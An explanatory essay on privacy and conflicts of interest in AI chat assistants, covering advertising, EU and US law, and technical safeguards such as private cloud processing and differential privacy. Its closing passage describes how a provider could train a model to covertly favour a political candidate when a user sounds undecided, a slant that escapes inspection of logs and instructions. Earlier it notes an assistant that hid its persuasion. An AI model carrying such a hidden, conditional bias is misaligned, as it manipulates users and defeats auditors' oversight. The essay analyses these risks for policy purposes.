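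When OpenAI adopted ads, it reversed an opinion its chief executive, Sam Altman, had expressed, rather than a promise. In 2024 he called ads combined with AI "uniquely unsettling" and described advertising as a "last resort", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI’s Big Shift*. He also argued that ads put a company's incentives at odds with its users' (Tubefilter's *OpenAI’s CEO said ads were a “last resort” business model* (2026)). Later he spoke of approaching ads "with great caution", while an internal document forecast $1 billion in 2026 from "free user monetization", Search Engine Land reported. Other internal documents projected a $14 billion loss by the end of that year, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* (2026). OpenAI announced ads in January 2026 and brought them to Europe in August (Euronews' *ChatGPT to start showing ads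 across Europe next week* (2026)). Calling ads a last resort left room to use them, so nobody could hold Altman to the remark, and a chief executive's dislike of ads is a weak safeguard when the company needs money.

OpenAI's published ad principles are firmer, but they still let the company use more of a user's chats to choose ads. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), the test ads would match the user's current conversation. By February, OpenAI could also match ads to past chats. This broke no promise, because OpenAI had promised only that users could turn personalization off. In March the company reported that ads had not affected its measures of users' trust and that users dismissed few ads (OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*). It cited these results as a reason to expand abroad, but outsiders can't check them.

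Some promises have held. *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?* (Zoltan, 2026) reports that Claude, the Gemini app and Perplexity still had no ads on 6 December 2026, although Google was hiring someone to bring ads to Gemini. Anthropic's no-ads promise was then only ten months old. Anthropic argues in *Claude is a space to think* that advertising incentives tend to grow once they become part of revenue targets. The promise limits steering users on behalf of advertisers, but it doesn't limit what Anthropic can learn from users in aggregate. Anthropic supported the promise with its own analysis of Claude conversations, which found that an appreciable share were sensitive or deeply personal.

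Promises to business customers have lasted longer. In March 2023 OpenAI stopped training on API data unless the customer agreed, and it has kept that default. A business can sue if a provider breaks their contract, and a large one can move a lot of spending to a competitor. For free accounts, however, the provider can replace the terms by showing users a pop-up.

### The GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable person, which includes most chat logs. A company must collect such data for specified purposes and may not reuse it for an incompatible one. To judge compatibility, it must consider the link between the purposes, the context, the nature of the data, the consequences for the person and any safeguards. The nurse asked for help with a letter, so selling her plans to a staffing agency would probably fail this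 test. The GDPR presumes that statistical work is compatible with the original purpose if there are suitable safeguards.

Each use also needs a legal basis, such as consent or *legitimate interest*. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. A company can rely on legitimate interest if the processing is necessary for that interest and the person's own interests and rights don't outweigh it. *ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's European policy relies on consent for ads that draw on past chats, and on legitimate interest for generic ads based on the current chat, location, time of day and device. Cornelißen points out that this is OpenAI's own view of the law and that no regulator or court has endorsed it.

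The EU's Court of Justice has limited how Meta can use personal data for advertising. In 2023 it rejected legitimate interest as a legal basis for Meta's personalized ads. In 2024 it ruled that a social network may not use all the data it holds about someone for targeted advertising without limits on time or type of data. An AI provider that searched years of someone's conversations to pick ads could break the same rule, even with that person's consent.

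Stricter rules apply to data revealing health, political opinions, religion, sexual orientation or trade union membership. A company needs explicit consent or another narrow exception to process this data, and a legitimate interest is not enough.

It is less clear what counts as revealing. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a user asks for heart-friendly recipes, the provider infers poor health, and the user starts seeing ads for medicines. The Court of Justice has tended to protect people in such cases. In 2022 it held that publishing the name of an official's partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation. In the 2023 Meta case, it added that the stricter rules apply even if the information is wrong and the company wasn't looking for it.

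If regulators literally applied the EU rule protecting data that reveal sensitive facts even indirectly, almost every long chat history would count as sensitive, because a model can find hints of a user's politics or health in ordinary conversation. A leaked 2025 draft of an EU reform would have protected only data that reveal such facts "directly", but the European Commission dropped that change before publishing its proposal.

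In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that even a broad reading gives people too little protection, because they can correct facts they supplied more easily than they can challenge a company's conclusions. They propose that companies justify high-risk inferences in advance, partly by showing that the method is reliable. A company would struggle to show this for a model that often mistook women for men, as Llama did in Zaman and Garimella's study.

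### Fines and a proposed exception for AI

Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. It found that the company had no legal basis for training on personal data, told users too little, did not verify their ages and failed to notify it of a data breach. The March 2023 breach let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, according to PPC Land's *How Europe’s AI privacy rules are being gamed*.

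In March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the fine without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains that OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary, which the Irish regulator recognised nine months before the fine. From then on, Ireland should have led the case. A commentary from the Cross-Border Data Forum describes the original findings as hard to dispute, and the Irish regulator can still pursue them. But setting up the subsidiary gained OpenAI a different regulator and years of delay. The fine equalled about six days of OpenAI's ad revenue at the rate reached by August 2026.

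The Italian authority also fined Luka, the maker of the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million in 2025. In July 2026 it fined Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, €158,000 for failings such as poor information and weak protection of minors (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*). None of these cases concerned steering or what a provider learns from many users together.

The GDPR may soon change. On 21 October 2026, EU governments agreed their position on a package of amendments, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments want to keep the existing definition of personal data and still have to negotiate with the European Parliament. The campaign group noyb objects to a new article on AI. According to noyb's *AI*, the article would let companies presume a legitimate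 interest in using almost any personal data "in the context of AI", including old chats, without asking for consent. People would keep the right to object in specific cases, but noyb does not consider this a new protection. If noyb is right, the balancing test would rarely stop a provider from training on its logs.

### Manipulation and very large services

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned some kinds of manipulation, whether or not they use personal data. The main ban applies only if all of these conditions hold:

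- The AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Their aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- People take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to someone or to a group.

The shopping assistant that hid its persuasion in Salvi and colleagues' experiment would probably meet the first three conditions but would be unlikely to meet the last, since the books were cheap. Steering the nurse into a bad job could qualify. A provider would be more likely to cause small losses to a million people, and it is unclear whether those add up to significant harm to a group.

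Another ban protects people whose age, disability, or social or economic situation makes them vulnerable, but the article does not mention temporary low moods. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. No regulator appears to have fined an AI provider under either ban.

The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). By January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce risks, including those to elections, fundamental rights and users' mental well-being. It must also undergo independent audits, publish a searchable archive of its ads and let approved researchers request data (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's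 DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*).

The designation rests on ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU, and Vermeulen and Lemoine say it remains open whether the duties cover conversations that don't involve a web search. The act bans online platforms from targeting ads using profiles based on sensitive data, but that ban does not extend to search engines, so regulators would have to rely on the GDPR instead.

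The Commission has enforced these duties against a social network. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for a defective ad archive and for obstructing researchers. Researcher access could help detect steering that test accounts would miss.

### American consumer and state law

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Stanford HAI reports that King and colleagues want one, along with opt-in training and automatic filtering of personal details. For now, much depends on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

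The deception test gives company promises some legal force. If OpenAI secretly let advertisers change ChatGPT's answers, the FTC could sue it for breaking its published principles. A company that openly changes a promise is in a stronger position, unless it applies the new rule to old data without consent. In 2004 the FTC brought a case against Gateway Learning, an educational products company, for doing that. Anthropic's 2025 change avoided this problem by covering only new or resumed chats.

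The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation. It began investigating OpenAI in 2023, and in 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how their companion chatbots work and how they handle users' personal information. Neither inquiry appears to have led to a penalty.

States have gone further in some respects. California's privacy law counts inferences as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile of someone's preferences, attitudes or psychological trends. Washington's health privacy law covers health facts that an algorithm derives from other data, and it lets individuals sue. In June 2026 a coalition of state attorneys general was investigating OpenAI, and New York had subpoenaed records on advertising, user data and protections for minors, according to HNGN's *A coalition of state attorneys general is investigating OpenAI over ChatGPT* (2026).

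### A duty of loyalty

Under most of these laws, a provider can act against the nurse's interests if she consented and the harm is not too severe. Jack Balkin of Yale Law School proposed a stronger rule in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). A *fiduciary*, such as a doctor or lawyer, must act in the interests of clients, who confide in the fiduciary and cannot easily judge the fiduciary's work. Balkin argues that some online companies are in a similar position and should owe their users duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty. They could still make money from users' data, but not by betraying or manipulating those users.

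In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan, who later led the FTC, and David Pozen rejected the idea that the law should require online companies to be loyal to their users. Directors of American companies already owe duties to shareholders, and Khan and Pozen doubted that a company could be loyal to its users while making money by exposing them to advertisers. They argued that a strict duty would destroy that business and a lenient one would change little. They also feared that the proposal would make dominant companies look trustworthy and distract lawmakers from reducing their power.

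Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that duties to shareholders never entitle a company to break the law. A legal duty to users would bind directors just as environmental law does, and companies would have to end some advertising practices. Balkin saw the duty as supplementing competition law, not replacing it.

This addresses the point about shareholders but leaves open how strict the duty should be. The analogy with a lawyer fits an assistant better than a social network, because people ask the assistant for advice. Showing a labelled ad for a clinic would probably be compatible with loyalty, but avoiding mention of the nurse's colleague because a clinic had paid for her to resign would not. Training on thumbs-up clicks is harder to judge, since flattery may please users while serving them badly. The Data Care Act, a federal bill based on the proposal, was first introduced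 in 2018 and has not become law.

### Privilege for AI conversations

Altman's proposed legal privilege for AI conversations would protect users from courts rather than from providers. The best precedent is *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), in which the US Supreme Court recognised a privilege for psychotherapy. The court reasoned that patients would not speak freely without it, so much of the evidence courts might want would never exist. People who cannot afford a therapist may confide in an AI assistant for similar reasons.

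Privilege also allows evidence to be withheld, and therapists accept duties in exchange. They can lose their licence, and many American states require or allow them to act on serious threats. AI providers have no equivalent licence. A broad privilege could also help OpenAI withhold evidence about its own conduct, such as the logs the *New York Times* wanted or the records British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered it to produce.

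A narrower privilege could avoid much of this. The user, not the company, would hold it. It would cover only the kinds of advice that a lawyer, doctor or therapist could keep confidential, with exceptions for planned crimes and for cases about the provider's own behaviour. Alone, it would not stop the provider from profiling the nurse, analysing her chats alongside other users' chats, or steering her. Legislators could grant the privilege only to conversations that the provider does not use for training, advertising or routine human review, which would give companies a reason to offer that kind of confidentiality.

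### Separating assistants from advertising

A law could also remove the conflict of interest by forbidding a company to run both an assistant and an advertising business. In 1906 the United States barred railways from transporting most goods they produced, and in 1933 it separated ordinary banking from most investment banking. Khan argued for similar rules in technology in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019). Regulators can see who owns a business more easily than they can detect each abuse. This would help considerably with AI assistants, since few participants noticed any bias when Salvi and colleagues' assistant hid its persuasion.

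The main drawback of separating assistants from advertising is that ads help pay for free access. Google and Meta would also have to give up either their assistants or their largest source of income, and American courts have been reluctant to order even smaller break-ups, such as making Google sell Chrome. Separation would fail if the advertising company could buy the same signals from the assistant company, so the law would have to restrict data sales too. Even after separation, a provider could still steer people toward its own products or political interests.

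The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights suggests a milder version. Regulators would ban paid influence over answers, order regular independent audits and require companies to separate the teams that optimise ads from those that shape the model's behaviour. This would preserve free access, but it would work only if auditors could see how the company trained and instructed its model.

### Controls inside the company

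A provider can limit which employees may open chats and record each time they do. These logs would help catch an employee who opened a particular user's chats out of curiosity, if somebody reads them. In 2014, after reports that Uber staff had tracked riders, the company claimed to closely monitor employees' access to rider data. According to the FTC, Uber built an automated monitoring system but stopped using it within a year. Uber settled the case in 2017 and agreed to outside privacy audits for 20 years. Access logs are less useful against aggregate analysis, because the analysts have permission to do it.

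Outside audits have missed serious problems too. Under a 2011 FTC settlement, Facebook had to hire an assessor every two years. The accounting firm PwC judged Facebook's privacy controls effective for the two years to February 2017, although the company had learned in 2015 that Kogan had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica. An auditor who only checks whether a company follows its own procedures can miss harm that the procedures don't address. To detect steering, an auditor would need to test the assistant with realistic user histories and examine its hidden instructions.

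Employees are often the first to know about misuse. Former employees helped expose Amazon's use of sellers' data, and leaked documents revealed Project Lily. EU law protects workers who report breaches of data protection rules. California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees of large developers who report violations of that law or catastrophic risks, such as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Selling a report about nurses would not count as a catastrophic risk. California also protects employees who report other lawbreaking, though someone who exposed a harmful but legal use of chat logs could have much less protection.

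### Rules for individuals and knowledge about groups

The table compares the main safeguards, including those that exist only as proposals.

| Safeguard | What it mainly limits | Who can check | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer policy | Whatever the provider promised | Mostly its own staff | The provider |
| Business contract | Training, and other uses the contract names | The customer, if it has audit rights | Both parties |
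| GDPR | Individual profiling | Regulators, and users who request their data | EU lawmakers |
| AI Act's bans on manipulation | Steering that causes significant harm | Regulators | EU lawmakers |
| Digital Services Act | Risks from steering and ads | Auditors, researchers and the Commission | EU lawmakers |
| FTC rules | Deception and unfair injury | The FTC | Congress |
| Duty of loyalty (proposed) | Profiling and steering against users' interests | Courts, if someone sues | Lawmakers |
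| Privilege (proposed) | Forced disclosure | Courts | Lawmakers |
| Separation (proposed) | Steering for advertisers | Regulators | Lawmakers |

None of these safeguards applies mainly to aggregate knowledge. The GDPR does not cover truly anonymous statistics, although it does cover producing them from personal data. California's privacy law also excludes aggregate information.

Suppose a provider studies its assistant's conversations with 10,000 nurses who have discussed leaving their jobs, and finds that most would stay for a one-time bonus of $1,000. It sells this finding to a hospital chain, which pays the bonus instead of a planned raise of $3,000 a year. The finding identifies nobody, so a nurse could not easily complain that the provider had disclosed her data. Nurses who never used the assistant also lose the raise.

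Opting out would not help the nurses much either. If 1,000 of the 10,000 refused to be included, the survey's margin of error would grow only from 0.98 to 1.03 percentage points. Each nurse controls her own record but has almost no control over what the others reveal about people like her. The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen makes this argument in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) and concludes that, in addition to individual rights, people need collective, democratic control over such uses of data.

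A few laws cover aggregated data. The EU's Digital Markets Act forbids the largest platforms from using their business customers' non-public data, explicitly including aggregated data, to compete with those customers. The act does not list AI assistants as a covered service, but Vermeulen and Lemoine think the Commission could now plausibly bring ChatGPT under the act's rules for search engines.

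American competition law could limit providers in some cases. In 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software used private data from competing landlords to recommend rents, and the company agreed in 2025 to restrict its use of such data. Prosecutors might bring a similar case if rival hospitals all set wages using one AI provider's reports. They would find it much harder to object if only one hospital chain bought a report.

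## Technical limits on what providers can see and learn

A law against selling reports on nurses works only if someone discovers them. A provider could also build its service so that it never holds the material needed to write one. If OpenAI stores the nurse's drafts but promises not to read them, a single employee with access can break the promise, a court can demand the drafts, and a new policy can allow other uses. If nobody at OpenAI could get a readable copy, the company would have to change its software or hardware before anyone there could read the drafts. That takes more people than opening a stored file, and in some designs it leaves a trace that outsiders can find.

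Apple, Meta and Google have each built a system of this second kind. It is still possible to view users' data in all three, and they differ mainly in who would have to cooperate to do so.

### How Private Cloud Compute works

End-to-end encryption hides WhatsApp messages between two people from the company that carries them. It can't fully protect a request to a cloud assistant, because the model needs readable text. Apple's answer, introduced in 2024, is to confine the readable text to a locked-down server. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the process:

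1. The iPhone, iPad or Mac uses its own model if it can. If the task is too demanding, it prepares a request for the cloud.
2. The device checks the server's *attestation*, a statement signed by the server's hardware that identifies the exact software it is running. This must match an entry in a public log, from which Apple can't remove anything without detection. If nothing matches, the device sends nothing.
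3. The device encrypts the request so that only a small set of approved servers can decrypt it.
4. A relay run by another company forwards the request and hides the device's IP address from Apple. A single-use token shows that the request is valid without identifying the user.
5. A server decrypts the request, runs the model and returns the answer.
6. The server's software deletes the request.

Apple left out administrators' usual tools, such as remote login and general-purpose logging, so only a few predefined measurements can leave the server. The server discards the keys to its storage at every restart, making any data left there by mistake unreadable. The system that assigns requests to servers cannot identify who sent them, so an attacker who took over one server could not direct the nurse's requests to it.

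If the nurse had talked through her three weeks of doubt with such a system, Apple would have no log of those conversations to study or to combine with other nurses' logs. The design can therefore prevent Apple both from profiling individual users and from building aggregate knowledge about them. Axios notes that this protection ends when a user passes a request on to ChatGPT through the phone.

### Weak points in Apple's design

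Attestation shows which software a server is running, but not whether that software behaves well. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) points out that cryptography alone can't force a server to delete a request. The software has to delete it, and somebody has to check that it does.

Apple publishes the finished programs and lets researchers run them on a Mac, though it may wait up to 90 days after a version enters the log. According to *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026), outsiders can't rebuild identical programs from source code, which makes it harder to confirm that the code they read is the code Apple runs. The paper's more basic concern is that approved software, which has legitimate access to the readable text, could learn from a request before deleting it unless an independently checked rule prevented this. There is no sign that Apple learns from requests this way.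 Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) notes that a server has to retain something to train on requests, though it can answer them without retaining anything.

A researcher at Sentry Security found a more ordinary flaw in Apple's Private Cloud Compute. It could have let an attacker write files with full administrator rights while a server was starting up and send data about its AI processing to an outside computer, according to Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes*. Wondrasek (2026), in *Private Cloud Compute and the Trust Infrastructure Behind Apple's OS 27*, explains that attestation covered the installed software but not certain configuration files, so a device checking the server could miss the change. Apple fixed the flaw and paid the researcher $150,000, and nobody appears to have used it against real users. The discovery is some evidence that outside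 inspection works, since the researcher found the flaw in the copy of the system that Apple provides for inspection.

In June 2026 Apple began extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, which use chips from NVIDIA and Intel. Apple still decides which software its devices will trust. Where a compromised part could leak users' data, attestation depends on at least two independent manufacturers, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer, and InfoQ (2026) reported in July that Apple had not yet updated its security guide.

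### Meta's and Google's versions

Meta announced Incognito Chat for WhatsApp and the Meta AI app on 13 May 2026. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) describes a design much like Apple's. The phone checks the server's software, a relay run by the internet company Fastly separates the request from the user's identity, and the model runs in a *trusted execution environment*, a part of the server designed so that even administrators can't read its memory. Meta keeps no copy of the chat, so it can't use it for advertising, as it does with ordinary Meta AI conversations. But users have to choose this mode, and it was still rolling out in August, according to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026).

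Two security firms had already reviewed the underlying system, which Meta first used for features such as summarising WhatsApp messages. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes one of the reviews, which found 28 problems, eight of them serious. In one, the server loaded some settings after the hardware had taken the software's fingerprint. A malicious insider at Meta could have used those settings to add code that copied every message to a secret server, and users' phones would still have approved the connection. Another would have let an attacker who broke into a server once reuse its attestation indefinitely on a fake server anywhere.

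Meta fixed both. Before launch, it fully resolved 16 of the 28 problems, partly resolved four, and left eight minor ones unresolved. The other review, described in NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), took 115 person-days. According to Christakis and Swire, one risk it identified was that Meta and the relay company could together link requests to users.

It is less certain that outsiders can check what Meta runs now. The internet company Cloudflare hosts the public logs meant for such checks. In May the security firm Secorizon reported that 30 of the 40 log sections it examined had never moved past their starting state and that the other ten were not yet active. TechRepublic points out that this casts doubt on the checking system but doesn't show that Meta could read anyone's chats.

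Google's equivalent, Private AI Compute, runs its Gemini models for features on Pixel phones. It is separate from the ordinary Gemini app, where Google can keep chats and show some of them to reviewers. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) report on a 100-person-day review of the system for Google. They found that someone might identify a user by timing requests through the relay, but rated this hard to exploit. Google replied that traffic from many simultaneous users makes this difficult. The review did not cover the phone apps or the underlying AMD-based platform.

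Their main conclusion was that the system is strong against a rogue administrator, but that Google "as a whole organization" could still decide to release users' data. A central Google system authorises the servers, and Google also designs the chips that process the text. The conclusion applies well beyond Google. Mathematical methods exist for computing on text that stays encrypted throughout, but they are many orders of magnitude too slow for AI.

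Private processing therefore protects users better from a curious employee than from a decision by the company's leaders. Public inspection makes such a decision riskier, and Apple allows more of it than Google. In November 2025, Google was publishing fingerprints of its system's programs but was still only planning to let outsiders inspect the programs themselves, so an outsider could have detected a change but not found out what it was.

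### Differential privacy

A provider that gives up access to individual chats may still want statistics about them. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith, 2006) introduced *differential privacy*, a way to produce statistics that reveal very little about any one person. The provider adds enough random noise that each possible result would be almost as likely if any one person's data were missing.

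Let M be the method that produces the result, and let D and D′ be two sets of data that differ only in one person's records. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

A smaller value of the parameter ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. At ε = 1, one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 2.7. At ε = 0.1 the limit is about 1.1, and at ε = 10 it is about 22,000, which guarantees almost no protection. Suppose a hospital manager thinks there is a 50% chance that the nurse's chats were included in the data behind a set of statistics. At ε = 1, seeing the statistics could raise that to at most 73%, even if the manager knew everything about the other people in the data.

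Suppose that 6,200 of the 10,000 nurses who discussed leaving would stay for a $1,000 bonus. At ε = 1, a standard method for adding noise to a simple count like this would change it by no more than three people about 95% of the time. Three people is 0.03 percentage points, compared with an ordinary sampling error of about 0.95 points. The hospital chain that wanted to replace a raise with a bonus would still learn what it needed, but nobody could confidently tell whether a particular nurse had been included.

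Differential privacy is designed to hide individuals while preserving population statistics, so it does not prevent a provider from gaining aggregate knowledge. It does limit what a provider can learn about small groups. On a ward with 12 nurses, an error of three could change the conclusion. Repeated counts weaken the protection because their privacy losses, measured by ε, add up. If a provider counted the same 10,000 or so nurses every week and wanted a total of ε = 1 for the year, each count could use only ε = 1/52. The noise would then stay within about 156 people, or 1.6 percentage points, 95% of the time, so the provider could still detect a large shift in mood.

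The protection noise gives users also depends on who holds the data before it is added. OpenAI adds noise to its public Signals figures but has the original messages, so the noise protects users from readers of the statistics but not from OpenAI. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a stricter arrangement, in which protected hardware does the counting and Google receives only anonymous totals. Clio's minimum group sizes serve a similar purpose without a mathematical guarantee. A provider using Google's arrangement could learn what nurses across a region want without being able to look up any individual nurse.

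### On-device models

A model that runs entirely on the nurse's phone sends the provider nothing, but phones can't run the best models. According to Wondrasek, Apple's most capable cloud model can handle about 32,000 tokens at once, while its on-device model can handle about 4,000. Four thousand tokens is roughly 3,000 English words, so the nurse's employment contract might not fit, let alone three weeks of conversation.

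Limited memory is one reason that models running on phones are less capable than the best available ones. Even Llama 3.3 70B, the older model that Zaman and Garimella used, needs about 35 gigabytes of memory if each of its 70 billion numbers takes up half a byte, and few phones have more than 16. A model on a phone can soften the tone of a letter, but someone who wants the best available advice on a difficult decision usually has to send the text to another computer.

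Providers can still gain aggregate knowledge when data is processed locally. In *federated learning*, each phone works out how its user's data would adjust a model, and a server combines the adjustments from many phones. Christakis and Swire mention this as one way Meta might improve its assistant without reading private chats, though Meta has not said whether it will use it.

### Removing names and using temporary chats

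Most providers rely on weaker measures that they can add to an ordinary service. Removing names from logs makes it harder to look someone up, but the remaining details can still identify a person when combined. Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code were enough to single out 87% of Americans, and Philippe Golle later put the figure at 63%. A model can also infer other traits from the remaining text. Removing names does almost nothing to limit what a provider can learn about its users in aggregate.

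Temporary chats stay out of a user's visible history and memory, and providers generally don't train on them, but the provider still receives readable text. OpenAI may keep a temporary chat for up to 30 days to check for abuse, and a court could demand it during that time or order OpenAI to keep it longer. A temporary chat would stop the nurse's resignation letter from coming up in a later conversation. Incognito Chat would look much the same to her, since it also starts fresh each time, but Meta would have no copy to hand over.

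### Sealed Mode

Neither kind of chat helps someone who wants both privacy and an assistant that remembers. Christakis proposes *Sealed Mode*, a clearly labelled part of an assistant for sensitive subjects, starting with health. It would have six main features:

- The provider would not train on the conversations.
- It would show no ads there and would not use the conversations to choose ads elsewhere.
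- The assistant could remember facts such as medications and allergies, but only within Sealed Mode, and the user could see and delete them.
- The provider would delete conversations quickly.
- Staff would read them only in exceptional cases that met set criteria, and the provider would record each one.
- Encryption and, where feasible, private processing would back up these rules.

One objection to Sealed Mode is that people would use it to hide abuse. Christakis would have the assistant refuse or redirect anything unrelated to health and keep automated checks for dangers such as imminent self-harm. Restricting the subject makes abuse harder, but it also excludes many people with good reasons for privacy. The nurse could ask about sleeping badly after night shifts, but the assistant might send her back to the ordinary chat if she asked for help resigning. Christakis thinks the same approach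 could extend to legal advice and other sensitive subjects, which would protect more people but also make abuse easier.

Christakis leaves open who should oversee Sealed Mode. Companies could make their own declarations, which would be quick but hard to verify. A technical standard or a regulator's certificate would be more credible but might not keep up with changes to the product.

Incognito Chat already meets most of the proposal and goes further by keeping no memory. Sealed Mode would give up some of that protection to make the assistant more useful.

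### What providers lose by not looking

Incognito Chat loses the conversation when the user closes the app or locks the phone. If the nurse came back the next day, she would have to tell the assistant again about the promise she made to her colleague. Many people will prefer an assistant that remembers, so they will keep giving providers their history. A provider could probably store an encrypted memory on the user's device, but Meta has not announced such a feature.

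Abuse also becomes harder to detect. Meta's model can still refuse a dangerous request, and safety classifiers run alongside it in the protected part of the server. The system can point someone considering suicide toward help, or temporarily block a user who keeps trying to get around the rules. But Meta doesn't learn what the user asked unless the user reports the chat.

Some of the detection described earlier, such as Anthropic's discovery of a network of automated accounts, would therefore be impossible. OpenAI's staff could at least debate whether to call the police in the Tumbler Ridge case, but Meta's staff would not know about a similar case in Incognito Chat.

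Swire and colleagues have long argued that encryption deprives police of less information than they claim, because police can also use location records, device data and many other sources. This argument is more convincing when police are investigating a known suspect than when they are trying to detect someone they don't yet suspect, since they have to know whose records to request.

Private processing can also protect the provider. Christakis and Swire observe that lawsuits against AI companies often depend on what the company knew or should have known about a user. A company that cannot read users' chats has less evidence to produce against itself. Victims could still argue that the company designed its safety filters badly, but would have fewer records to prove it.

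Meta's approach to privacy varies by product. Five days before it announced Incognito Chat, it withdrew optional end-to-end encryption from Instagram's private messages. Meta said few people used the feature, but some observers suspected pressure from police and child-safety groups.

Safety researchers would lose data too. They study real conversations to find out where a model gives harmful advice or how users get around its rules. Volunteers and artificial conversations can replace some of this data, but people in crisis may be the most likely to choose a private mode and the least likely to volunteer. Differentially private totals could show, for example, that the model was refusing more requests about weapons, but not which account to close.

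### What each safeguard leaves

The table assumes that each safeguard works as intended.

| Safeguard | Individual profiles | Aggregate knowledge | Control of the channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private processing | Mostly prevents them | Prevents it, unless the provider collects totals | Remains |
| Differential privacy | Hides each person in the results, but not in any logs the provider keeps | Survives, except for small groups | Remains |
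| On-device model | Prevents them | Prevents it, unless devices send back totals or model updates | Remains, unless the user installs another model |
| Removing names | Makes them harder to build | Survives | Remains |
| Temporary chat | Keeps the chat out of memory; the provider can read it for a time | May survive | Remains |
| Sealed Mode (proposed) | Confines them to one part of the assistant | Bans training, but not explicitly statistics | Remains |

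The last column hardly varies because these safeguards restrict what reaches the provider, while steering depends on what the provider sends to users. Someone has to choose the model and write its instructions. A model in a sealed server could still mention a clinic chain that had paid to be included, even if the provider never learned which users had received the mention.

Public logs could make such steering easier to catch. The log for Meta's message summaries includes fingerprints of the model's instructions, so a change to the instructions should show up in the log, although the fingerprints don't reveal the instructions themselves. Apple's design also makes it hard to give a special version of the software to one chosen user.

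But a provider could build the slant into the model itself. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* notes that a model's weights can make its behaviour depend on its input in complex ways that ordinary code would not reveal. A provider could train a model to favour one candidate only when a user sounded undecided. The same approved model would run for everyone, and no record of the conversation would need to leave the server.
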